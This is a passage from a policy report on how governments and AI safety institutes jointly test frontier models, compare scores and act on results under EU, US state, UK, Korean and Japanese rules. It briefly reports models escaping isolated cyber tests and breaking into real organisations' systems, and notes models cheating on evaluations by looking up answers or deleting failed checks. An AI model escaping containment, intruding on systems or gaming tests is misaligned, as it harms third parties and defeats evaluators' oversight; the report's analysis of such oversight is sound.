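This evaluation also dealt with two weaknesses of the July exercise. The institutes scored competence and safety separately, and left out a safety criterion if the agent never reached the step where it could have leaked anything. They also gave the automated judge narrower factual questions, such as whether an email contained an API key (a kind of password for software) rather than whether it contained "sensitive information". People who checked a tenth of the runs agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's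 runs and 95.6% in Korea's. The comparison with July is rough, because the judges in that exercise had to give one verdict on a whole run and work in nine languages. Still, writing better questions seems to improve grading with little extra effort.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

The number of countries named on a joint report is a poor guide to who did the testing. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, used the published record of all three exercises to code what each member had done. This produced 29 records, ten for each of the first two exercises and nine for the third.

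| Member | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July exercise, but Singapore ran and scored them. Canada translated prompts, graded responses and analysed cyber results, but there is no record of it running a model either, so money can't fully explain which members ran models. However, the pilot's report doesn't describe what the seven members other than its leaders did, and the records don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models.

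Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in an evaluation does not enable a country to run one independently. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work. That would help with mutual recognition, because a government that has run a test itself can better judge someone else's. But it would cost more, and there are good reasons to divide the work. In February, the members who only graded responses helped reveal how unreliable the automated judge was, probably the most useful finding of that exercise.

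Concentrating the work in Singapore and London allowed the exercises to continue when the United States stepped back, because the institutes there already knew how to lead them. Losing either institute, however, would probably be much harder for the Network.

Since July 2025, however, the Network seems to have stopped running joint exercises, or at least publishing them. Adan and colleagues found no later exercise as of October 2026, and Baek and colleagues also refer to the July exercise as the last one on agents. The members have since produced written guidance together, but in the joint testing known from 2026 they worked in pairs, Singapore with South Korea and the UK with the US.

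### Doing the same with an unreleased model

The exercises are good evidence that institutes on several continents can run the same test and work out why their results differ. They are much weaker evidence that ten governments could do this while a developer waits to release a model, because none of the reports mentions testing an unreleased one.

In the pilot, the institutes found Singapore's error by sharing their code and the model's full answers. With an unreleased model, a British tester might need the developer's permission to show its answers to a colleague in Singapore. Testers would also have less time. The pilot used only three public sets of questions and was spread over two months, while the US executive order allows the government up to 30 days with a model. Members could translate prompts and check their automated judges in advance, but they could not read the new model's responses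 until they had access to it.

The exercises also avoided most of the subjects of greatest concern to governments. They covered cyber skills but not whether models could help with biological or chemical weapons, an area where testers keep many of their methods and results secret. The February report names the two models in the language tests but does not match them to their scores, and the July report does not name its models. Withholding this information was reasonable for research on methods, but it meant that the members never had to agree on whether to publish a bad result about a particular company's product.

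The British and American tests of Claude and o1 in 2024 involved unreleased models, but only two governments took part, and they used largely separate methods. A sensible next step would be for a developer to give three or four institutes early access to one model and let them compare their full records. The institutes could start with cyber tasks, because they already share software for these and scoring them depends least on human judges.

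## Written standards for comparing test results

When the institutes disagreed in their joint exercises, their staff could read each other's code and work out why. A government that receives only a report can't do that, so it can compare another country's score with its own only if the report explains how the testers got the score, in terms both countries use the same way. Since January 2026, the US government and the Network have each published guidance on how to run and report such tests.

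### What has to match before two scores can be compared

Testers make at least seven choices that affect a model's score. They choose the questions or tasks, which the model may have seen in training. They write the prompt, decide which tools an agent gets, and set a token budget. They also decide how many attempts to allow, who or what grades the answers, and which statistic to report.

The number of attempts allowed per task can greatly change a score. Suppose again that a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, and that it takes a test of 200 tasks. An institute that allows one attempt per task expects a score of about 10%. The standard error is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200, or 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way. An institute that counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds expects a score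 of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, with a margin of about 7 points.

The gap between the two scores is 55 points, far more than sampling error could explain. Using 20,000 tasks would shrink the first institute's margin of error to less than half a point but leave the gap as it was. Both institutes could report correct error bars, and a reader who saw only the scores and error bars would conclude that they had tested two very different models.

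The reader also cannot convert one score into the other with a formula, because that works only if every task is equally hard for the model. An average of 10% can come from very different scores on individual tasks.

| What the institute reports | Every task has a 10% chance | Half the tasks have a 20% chance, half have none | 20 tasks always succeed, 180 never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 10% | 10% | 10% |
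| At least one success in ten | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| Ten successes in ten | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 10% |

Real models fall between these extremes. In the July 2025 exercise, attempts at about half of the easier cyber tasks sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. An institute that makes ten attempts at each task and records each result can work out all three rows of the table, while one that makes a single attempt can work out only the first. The easiest way to make scores comparable is therefore to make several attempts at each task and report how many succeed.

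The row most relevant to a government depends on the danger. The 65% figure better fits an intruder who can try ten times and see immediately whether the attack worked, unless failed attempts alert the defenders. The 10% figure better fits a novice who has ten different laboratory protocols and cannot tell which one is right. For a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised, the bottom row is the relevant one.

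NIST AI 800-3, a report published in February 2026, addresses a further statistical choice, whether a score describes how a model did on one fixed set of questions or estimates how it would do on a much larger set of similar ones. ExecutiveGov notes that the two can differ and need different calculations. In the last column of the table, the model's score on those 200 tasks is exactly 10%, however often anyone repeats the test. But if the tasks are a sample from thousands of similar ones, another 200 might easily have included 16 or 24 that the model could solve. The estimate for the larger set therefore still has a margin of about 4 points, which only more tasks can reduce.

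The report recommends a family of statistical models that can account for differences in difficulty between questions. NIST tried them on 22 frontier models' results on three common benchmarks and found that the statistical models often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. They have to be set up correctly, though, and two institutes would also need to say which of the two quantities they were estimating.

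### An American draft and eight points of agreement

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is the most detailed of the official texts. CAISI released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. CAISI does not appear to have published a final version by early December. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff at developers, companies that use AI and outside testers. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

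The draft addresses several of the seven choices. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language summary, gives an example budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's input and output, so that no model wins by using unlimited computing power. The draft also recommends recording settings such as reasoning effort and temperature. To detect whether a model has trained on the test, it suggests putting "canary strings", unique sequences of characters, in the test files. A model that can reproduce the string has probably seen the file.

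Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on its researchers' work on AI agents to argue that the draft should make reliability a separate objective. The table above supports this view, because a model can score well on "at least one success in ten" and still be very unreliable.

Two weeks after the American draft appeared, the Network published its own, much shorter list, which AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. The members agreed on eight points:

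- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design or run it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others, in principle, to repeat the work.
- They should decide whether they want a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly.
- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.
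- They should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation behind it.
- They should make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
- They should estimate uncertainty and make the test realistic enough for the results to apply outside it.
- They should consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently across them.

Evaluators are unlikely to object to any of these points, but both institutes in the example could follow all eight and still report 10% and 65%. The points would help a reader see why the scores differ, but they don't specify how many attempts to allow.

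The members also listed five unsettled questions. They asked whether evaluations should start from a risk model, a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. They also asked what evaluators should prioritise, what information they should share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it. The question about risk models may be the most important for comparing scores, because the choice between one attempt and ten is partly a judgement about what an attacker could do.

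### What the Network's first guide tells evaluators to do

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a longer document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They wrote it for third-party evaluators (testers outside the company that built the model), particularly new ones. It assumes these evaluators will mostly use existing benchmarks.

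The evaluator starts with the reason for the test, such as comparing two models or assessing the risk that criminals will misuse one, and then defines the "measurement construct", the specific ability the test is meant to measure. "Science" would be too vague, but "answering graduate-level science questions" might do. If the ability has several parts, the evaluator should measure them separately or make sure that one part doesn't distort the result for another. In 2024, for example, three cryptography puzzles accounted for much of o1's lead on the American cyber test. Separate scores for cryptography and other skills would have made that obvious.

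The next requirement is construct validity, meaning that the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The evaluator has to explain why the chosen tasks are relevant to the real-world ability, compare the benchmark with similar ones, and discuss its limitations. The members recommend reading some of the questions by hand. They also warn against "saturated" benchmarks, on which the best models all score too highly for the results to distinguish them.

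They sensibly warn that evaluators who insist on software that can grade every answer will tend to test abilities that software can grade easily, even when those are not the abilities they care about. Evaluators should therefore decide deliberately whether to automate, and check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

The evaluator then writes a protocol, the full set of procedures for the test. The results should allow meaningful comparison, the conditions should resemble real use as far as practical, and the cost should be manageable. These three principles can conflict, since a realistic task is often expensive and hard to standardise.

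The most specific advice is about elicitation. The members say that tuning prompts on the questions used for the final score is one of the most common and most consequential mistakes. They suggest splitting the questions into three non-overlapping sets: two to five questions for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

This protects against overrating the model but makes the final score less precise. With 200 tasks, an evaluator following these proportions would have only 40 to 60 left for the final test. At 50 tasks, the margin of error on a score of 10% is about 8 points either way, twice the margin with all 200. The members acknowledge the problem in a footnote, where they call the percentages a rule of thumb and say that the absolute size of the sets used for exploring and tuning is usually what matters. For a small benchmark,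 it would often make more sense to tune on different but similar tasks and keep the whole benchmark for the final test.

The remaining advice covers many details without which a bare score could mislead readers. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a model's answers fully repeatable, because of how providers batch requests. Two companies can serve the same model with different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save money. Evaluators should record the provider, the version of the model and of the test code, the reasoning effort, and whether safeguards were on. They should keep complete logs of what the model and any automated judge wrote, and search them for cheating, such as looking up answers online or deleting a check that the model's code had failed.

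The members advise catching a badly served model by comparing early results with the developer's own scores or other published ones, and investigating large differences. This will find real faults, but an evaluator who looks for mistakes only when its results differ from the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer. Before a model's release, the developer's scores may be the only ones available for comparison. It would be safer to look just as hard for mistakes when the scores match.

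### The same grading, but not always the same prompts

The document's most useful idea for comparing countries' results is to distinguish grading outputs from generating them. The Network recommends always keeping grading comparable by using the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. Otherwise, a difference in scores might only mean that one grader was stricter than another.

Generating the outputs is more complicated. If testers want to know how models respond to a particular prompt, they should use that prompt for all of them. But the same prompt may suit one model and handicap another, so if testers want to know what each model can do, they should look for good conditions for each, even though the prompts and settings will then differ.

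In the 2024 pilot's reading test, the same model scored higher the more work an institute had put into its prompt. The differences between prompts were a flaw if the test was meant to compare institutes under identical conditions, but if it was meant to find out what the model could do, the highest score, from the American institute, was the most informative.

When governments get different results in tests for dangerous abilities, they should usually give the most weight to the highest valid score. Averaging it with results from weaker elicitation would understate what a determined user could achieve. The score has to come from questions that the testers did not use for tuning, and from a grader that both governments accept. Otherwise, the highest score might reflect luck or lenient grading.

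Using the same automated judge may not be enough either. The joint exercises found that automated judges made more mistakes in some languages than in others, so the same judge can be less accurate on one set of answers than on another. Each institute could publish its judge's error rate against human graders for each language and type of task, which would be more useful to foreign readers than the judge's name alone.

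Giving every model the same budget makes results easier to compare, but it can also be unfair. A limit on tokens favours models that reason briefly, while a limit on money favours models that are cheap to run, even if they use many more tokens. Testers who compare models from different companies or countries should therefore show how the ranking changes with the budget.

### Most of the tests that matter for risk are outside the guide

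The Network's document leaves out much of the testing that governments do. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), human uplift studies, or expert assessments of specialised work. It also excludes tests of agents. The members think many of its practices apply to these tests, but that agents raise extra problems, such as how to isolate the test environment. The document does not explain how to build a new evaluation or interpret the results.

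Starting with automated tests was reasonable, because they are cheap and will probably be among the first that a new evaluator runs. But AISI advises against drawing strong conclusions from them. A government worried about a new model's hacking skills will mostly want agent tests. A government worried about biological weapons will learn more from an uplift study than from a set of questions. Both will want to know how long the model's safeguards would hold. The members have not yet agreed on a common text for agent tests, uplift studies or safeguard tests.

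The guide's omission of interpretation matters most for the 10% and 65% in the example. Evaluators who follow the guide should document which statistic they chose and make sure it reflects what they are trying to measure, but the guide would not help a minister decide whether either figure is alarming.

Some of these gaps may soon narrow. After the Seoul meeting, the members planned to work on further best practices, particularly for agents. The American centre's draft on uplift studies, discussed in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), may narrow the gap on uplift. For now, the Network's guide refers readers interested in uplift to a paper from RAND, an American research organisation.

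### What to share and what to test first

Alongside the July document, three member institutes each published their own answers to some of the open questions. The other members have not necessarily accepted these answers.

Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible about what an evaluation is for and how the testers ran it. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute would make exceptions for sensitive details, such as cyber datasets, successful jailbreaks and questions about weapons. Publishing these could help criminals and spoil the tests by letting developers train on them.

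Max Fenkell, head of policy at Scale AI, is also worried about the second risk. He told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Scale AI keeps its DualChem questions private, which protects the score from overfitting but makes it harder to check, because a foreign institute can't repeat a test it can't see.

Institutes could solve part of this problem by sharing counts of successes for each task. A table could show that a model solved task 1 in three of ten attempts and task 2 in none, without revealing the tasks. Another government could then calculate the single-attempt rate, the ten-attempt rate and the sampling error for itself. It would still have to trust that the tasks were good, but the two governments could compare the same kind of figure. The Network's guide asks evaluators to keep detailed records, and a short common format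 for sharing them would be a useful addition.

Another option is for developers to submit their models to a body that holds the test questions. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on hidden datasets in an environment it controls. Organisations can submit a dataset or a model, and NIST applies the same data, measures and scoring to each model. The first tasks concern quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, so this is not a programme for frontier risks. But the same design could let several governments contribute secret tasks without showing them to one another. They would have to trust whoever ran the environment, and developers would have to be willing to submit unreleased models.

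France's institute, INESIA, recommended that when time, money and access are short, evaluators first ask what decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what happens next. It advised them to begin with light tests and continue only if these give some reason to look more closely. This is good advice for one government, but it could make results from different countries harder to compare. Governments facing different decisions would sensibly stop at different points, so one might have only a quick test of an ability that another had examined for weeks. A small set of tests that everyone ran first would reduce the problem.

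Singapore's institute recommended testing complete AI systems in realistic environments with representative data, and measuring how a system reached its result as well as whether it succeeded. It proposed combining fixed rules, AI judges and human graders. The papers did not resolve the questions about risk models and report templates.

### How American is the common method?

The Network's guide refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 about ten times for more detail, and takes its three principles for designing a protocol from the same document. This supports NIST's remark in February that the members' consensus owed much to CAISI.

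Still, the influence went in several directions. In the guide, the members use AISI's term "capability elicitation" for what the Americans call "performance optimisation". The three-way split of test questions also comes from AISI. The members recommend British and Singaporean testing software, cite Singapore's guidance on testing applications, and mention in a footnote that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. For log analysis, they refer readers to a joint paper by AISI and CAISI.

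The Americans probably influenced the choice of subject more than the details. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting about automated evaluations and published a draft on them the following month, and the Network then made them the topic of its first guide. This doesn't prove that the Americans set the agenda, because the members had their own reasons to begin there. But a detailed draft is a natural starting point because it saves everyone else a lot of work. If the members take up uplift studies next year, they will have another American draft to start from.

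This need not worry the other members much. Advice to make repeated attempts or validate a judge does not favour American companies, and anyone could comment on the draft. A government can also use an American method without having to accept an American result. Using the same method may even make such results easier to challenge, because a foreign institute can ask whether CAISI's testers followed a step that CAISI itself recommended.

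Partners have reason to read the drafts carefully, since the centre's mandate includes securing American "dominance" of international standards. Choices about budgets, benchmarks and languages could favour some countries' models over others, even unintentionally. A more immediate weakness is that much of the detail is in a document that NIST can still revise or withdraw. The other members could easily fix this by copying the parts they rely on into their own guide.

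NIST is also developing methods that are less concerned with comparison. In August it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". A hospital and a bank could both follow the method and produce results with little in common. That is fine if each wants to know whether a system suits its own work, but it is not much help to two governments comparing results for the same frontier model.

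### Formal standards

None of these texts is a formal standard. The main international bodies that set formal standards are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards organisations. The two develop AI standards jointly. A standard commonly takes several years, whereas the Network finished its guide about seven months after the San Diego meeting.

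Some existing ISO/IEC standards are relevant to frontier testing, but they do not settle how to score a model. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. A certificate can give a foreign government some confidence that a developer has procedures for assessing risks, but it does not show how many attempts a model had at a cyber task. ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness, defines reliability, which would help testers use the word consistently but would not give them a common way to measure it.

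ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard for the competence and impartiality of testing laboratories, may be more useful in the long run. It covers matters the Network's guide largely omits, such as whether a laboratory is free from pressure over its results. However, accreditation normally applies to particular kinds of test, so assessors need reasonably stable methods to judge a laboratory against. That might be feasible for a fixed set of automated questions, but it would be much harder for jailbreak testing, where skilled attackers keep changing their techniques.

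The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are developing standards to support the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's original request to them concentrated on high-risk uses, such as hiring software, rather than on frontier models. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act lets developers rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised European standard is available. A harmonised standard is one that the EU formally recognises, so developers who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. If Europe writes one for frontier evaluations, choices that the Network leaves to each evaluator, such as the number of attempts, could have legal consequences for American developers.

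## What a test result triggers in each jurisdiction, and whether others accept it

Governments could get the same worrying result from the same test of a model and have very different powers to act on it. The European Commission could, in some circumstances, keep the model off the market, while a British minister could only ask the developer to hold it back. California's main safety law might not apply to the model if the developer used too little computing power to train it.

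### One model under seven sets of rules

Suppose a large American company is about to release a general-purpose model. Testers find that it would give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon but is only average at hacking. Training it took 6 × 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). Developers often estimate this figure by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. With 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵.

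| Jurisdiction | What brings a model under the rules | The example model | What the rules lead to for a covered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Covered | The developer must make the risk acceptable; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
| UK | No frontier law | Not covered | No legal duty; AISI can warn the developer and ministers |
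| California | More than 10²⁶ operations | Not covered | Publication of risk assessments; incident reports |
| New York, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Not covered | Much the same, with faster incident reports |
| South Korea | At least 10²⁶ operations, plus other conditions | Not covered | A risk management system and reports to the science ministry |
| Japan | No threshold | No specific duty | Government guidance and advice |
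| US federal government | A classified cyber benchmark | Probably not covered | Voluntary early access for the government |

The model used six times the computing power of the EU's threshold but 40% less than the threshold in California, New York and South Korea. Only EU law would attach definite consequences to the biology result. American officials could still put pressure on the company or use export controls, as they did against Anthropic in June, but the company could not predict from any published rule when they would do so.

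In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to present a systemic risk. To contest this, the developer would have to show that the model's capabilities do not present such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). This company would struggle to show that with the biology result on record.

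The two American state laws set the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A "frontier model" is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and a "large frontier developer", which has the most duties, also has annual revenue above $500 million. New York's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts), according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If the company used another 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train the example model to write better software, the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the New York law would apply, even though the model might be no more dangerous than before.

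### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate training compute before anyone has tested the model. In 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended them as an easy way to pick out the few models that deserve closer attention without burdening small companies. At the time, the most capable language models were consistently the ones with the most training compute. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, publicly questioned in 2024 whether rules should depend on computing power or on a model's actual risks, but in 2025 he signed a law with a compute threshold.

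The link between computing power and ability has since weakened. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote on 4 December 2026 that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year. Many took far fewer, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

Anthropic is still subject to the state laws, because a company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) names Anthropic among those that must register in New York. But a frontier developer has to publish a report on a new model only if that model is itself above the threshold. A state could therefore register one of the world's leading developers and have no legal right to a report on most of that developer's new models. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less careful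 company might not.

One possible replacement is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed it as a basis for shared safety standards. Kaplan's figures show that loss alone is an unreliable guide to capability. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scores much worse (137 against 149), so a limit on pretraining loss would have caught GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that loss also varies with how a developer splits text into tokens, which makes it hard to compare companies.

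The best available option is probably to use a low compute threshold to choose which models to test, then use capability tests to decide what to do about them. The EU's rules come closest to this. They use a lower threshold, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. Under the Commission's guidance, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

The EU's threshold will also become outdated. Suppose developers need only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same ability. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027, barely above the EU's threshold. *Article 51* requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. Changes to the California and New York definitions are already overdue.

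### What the EU requires of the developer

The AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can meet these requirements. Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, but Meta had not as of May, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, and can expect more questions about how it complies.

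The benefit of signing is slightly unclear. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a presumption that the company complies with the Act, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines tiers of measurable capability and explains which tiers it considers acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to draw out a model's full capabilities. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must take the necessary steps, such as delaying or restricting the release, and must add protections and reassess the risk before proceeding.

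The company would therefore have to deal with the example model's biology result before release, but it would be applying tiers it had drawn up itself. Another signatory with an equally capable model might have set stricter tiers, because the EU requires signatories to act on dangerous results without giving them a common definition of a dangerous result.

Before release, the company must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report that justifies the company's decision. The report must include all the relevant test results, an explanation of how the testers elicited them, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples will not reveal every fault in a test, but the Office can ask for more. The report is a better starting point for judging a test than the bare scores that governments usually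 publish.

Appendix 3 of the Code requires test results to be valid and reproducible. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the criminals in the risk scenario could. They must also have suitable access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with the fewest safeguards. Under the appendix, 20 business days is enough time for most tests.

A signatory must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or the signatory cannot find anyone qualified despite searching early. The second exemption is generous because there are so few qualified evaluators. A signatory that uses it must treat the missing test as added uncertainty, but decides for itself how much weight to give it.

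Twenty business days is about four weeks, close to the 30 days the American executive order allows. One testing period could therefore serve both systems if European-approved evaluators could work alongside the Americans. This would probably need an explicit agreement, since the White House reportedly asked AISI in September to wait its turn.

### What the Commission can do itself

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and request that the developer take measures, including withdrawing or recalling the model. It can also fine developers that break the rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

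Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for the same access as the developer's employees when it evaluates a model, including access to the model's weights (its trained parameters). It can also tell the developer to switch off logging that would show what the testers did. AISI has to negotiate for such access. The Commission can appoint outside experts after checking whether they have worked for any developer in the previous 12 months.

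In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. An alarming test score is not enough, because the Commission also needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The example company might avoid an order by showing that it had assessed the biology risk properly and added strong safeguards. Commission officials and the company could disagree about whether the safeguards were strong enough, and the Code contains no number to settle it.

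The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The Commission's enforcement of its social media rules suggests that it will open cases quickly but take much longer to impose fines.

The Commission's first targets under the AI Act may be OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated cyber test and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during evaluations. The testing company Irregular had mistakenly given Claude real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).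 The Commission sent each company two requests for information and had received their replies by 24 November.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as that month, though it might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

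The cases would test how far the Act applies before release. Some lawyers think it does not apply to models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could act on an escape but might have no right to examine an unreleased model that had stayed contained.

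### Disclosure and advice elsewhere

In the UK, AISI could tell the company about the biology result, help it improve its safeguards and warn ministers. AISI or ministers could urge the company to delay the launch, but no British law on frontier models would require it to. The company might well agree anyway, since it would not want to launch against a government institute's public advice.

California's law would not stop the release either, even if the model were above the threshold. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach". The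 law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

A company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives the framework some legal force. The penalty also gives a cautious company a reason to write vaguely, because a promise to delay a release after a certain test score is easier to enforce than a promise to take results seriously.

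New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state has also founded a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems, with $55 million in donations and capital. That is more than five times CAISI's yearly budget, though the centre will presumably spend it over several years. An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day and adds independent audits.

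South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's law in design but much milder. Its frontier safety duties apply to systems that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The developer must identify and reduce risks, monitor for safety incidents and report to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate and order a company to correct violations. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so a large developer would worry more about a correction order and the publicity.

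Japan's 2025 AI law has no compute threshold and no fines. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance and advice. Like Britain's approach, Japan's depends on companies' willingness to cooperate, but Japan's is set out in a statute. For the example model, a Japanese tester's warning would have about the same legal effect as a British one.

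### What accepting another country's test would require

None of these laws requires a regulator to accept a foreign institute's assessment of a frontier model. Governments would have to settle at least four things for mutual recognition to work.

Governments would need a way to accredit testers. An independent body would have to check that each institute has the skills to find dangerous abilities and the freedom to report them. Such a check would naturally cover the move of CAISI officials to the White House and AISI's dependence on companies' goodwill. Accreditation bodies in many countries already accept one another's approval of ordinary testing laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025, so governments would not have to invent the whole system.

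They would also need a protocol that fixes the tasks, the number of attempts and the amount of elicitation. An institute could use the Network's guidance to explain these choices, but would still be free to make different ones. That freedom is harmless in research, but if a result can keep a product off the market, a company will look for the approved tester whose choices suit it best.

Secrecy also makes it harder for governments to accept each other's results. The accepting government must see enough of the evidence to trust it, while the developer and the testing government must trust every recipient to protect it. EU confidentiality rules protect what companies tell the AI Office, and much American testing takes place in classified settings. A European official might therefore be asked to accept an American result without seeing the test, while the American tester could not see the company's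 report to Brussels. Other governments would most want to check the most sensitive results, but those would be the hardest to share.

Finally, governments would have to agree on who is liable for mistakes. If Japan accepted a British test that had missed a danger, Japanese victims might want to sue the developer, the institute or their own government. Testing can also cause harm directly, as Irregular's error showed. An institute that could be liable in ten countries for one badly configured server would have good reason not to offer its services. The usual answer is to leave responsibility with the manufacturer, but then the accepting government must be able to hold a foreign manufacturer to account.

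### How the Common Criteria do it

Governments already recognise one another's security tests of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. The tests follow the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408). A group of North American and European governments signed the recognition arrangement in 1998, and about 30 countries now take part.

The manufacturer describes what its product protects and how. A licensed laboratory tests these claims. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which the other members accept. Some members only accept certificates, so a country can benefit without its own laboratories. Experts from other members periodically check each issuing body, partly by observing one of its certifications in progress.

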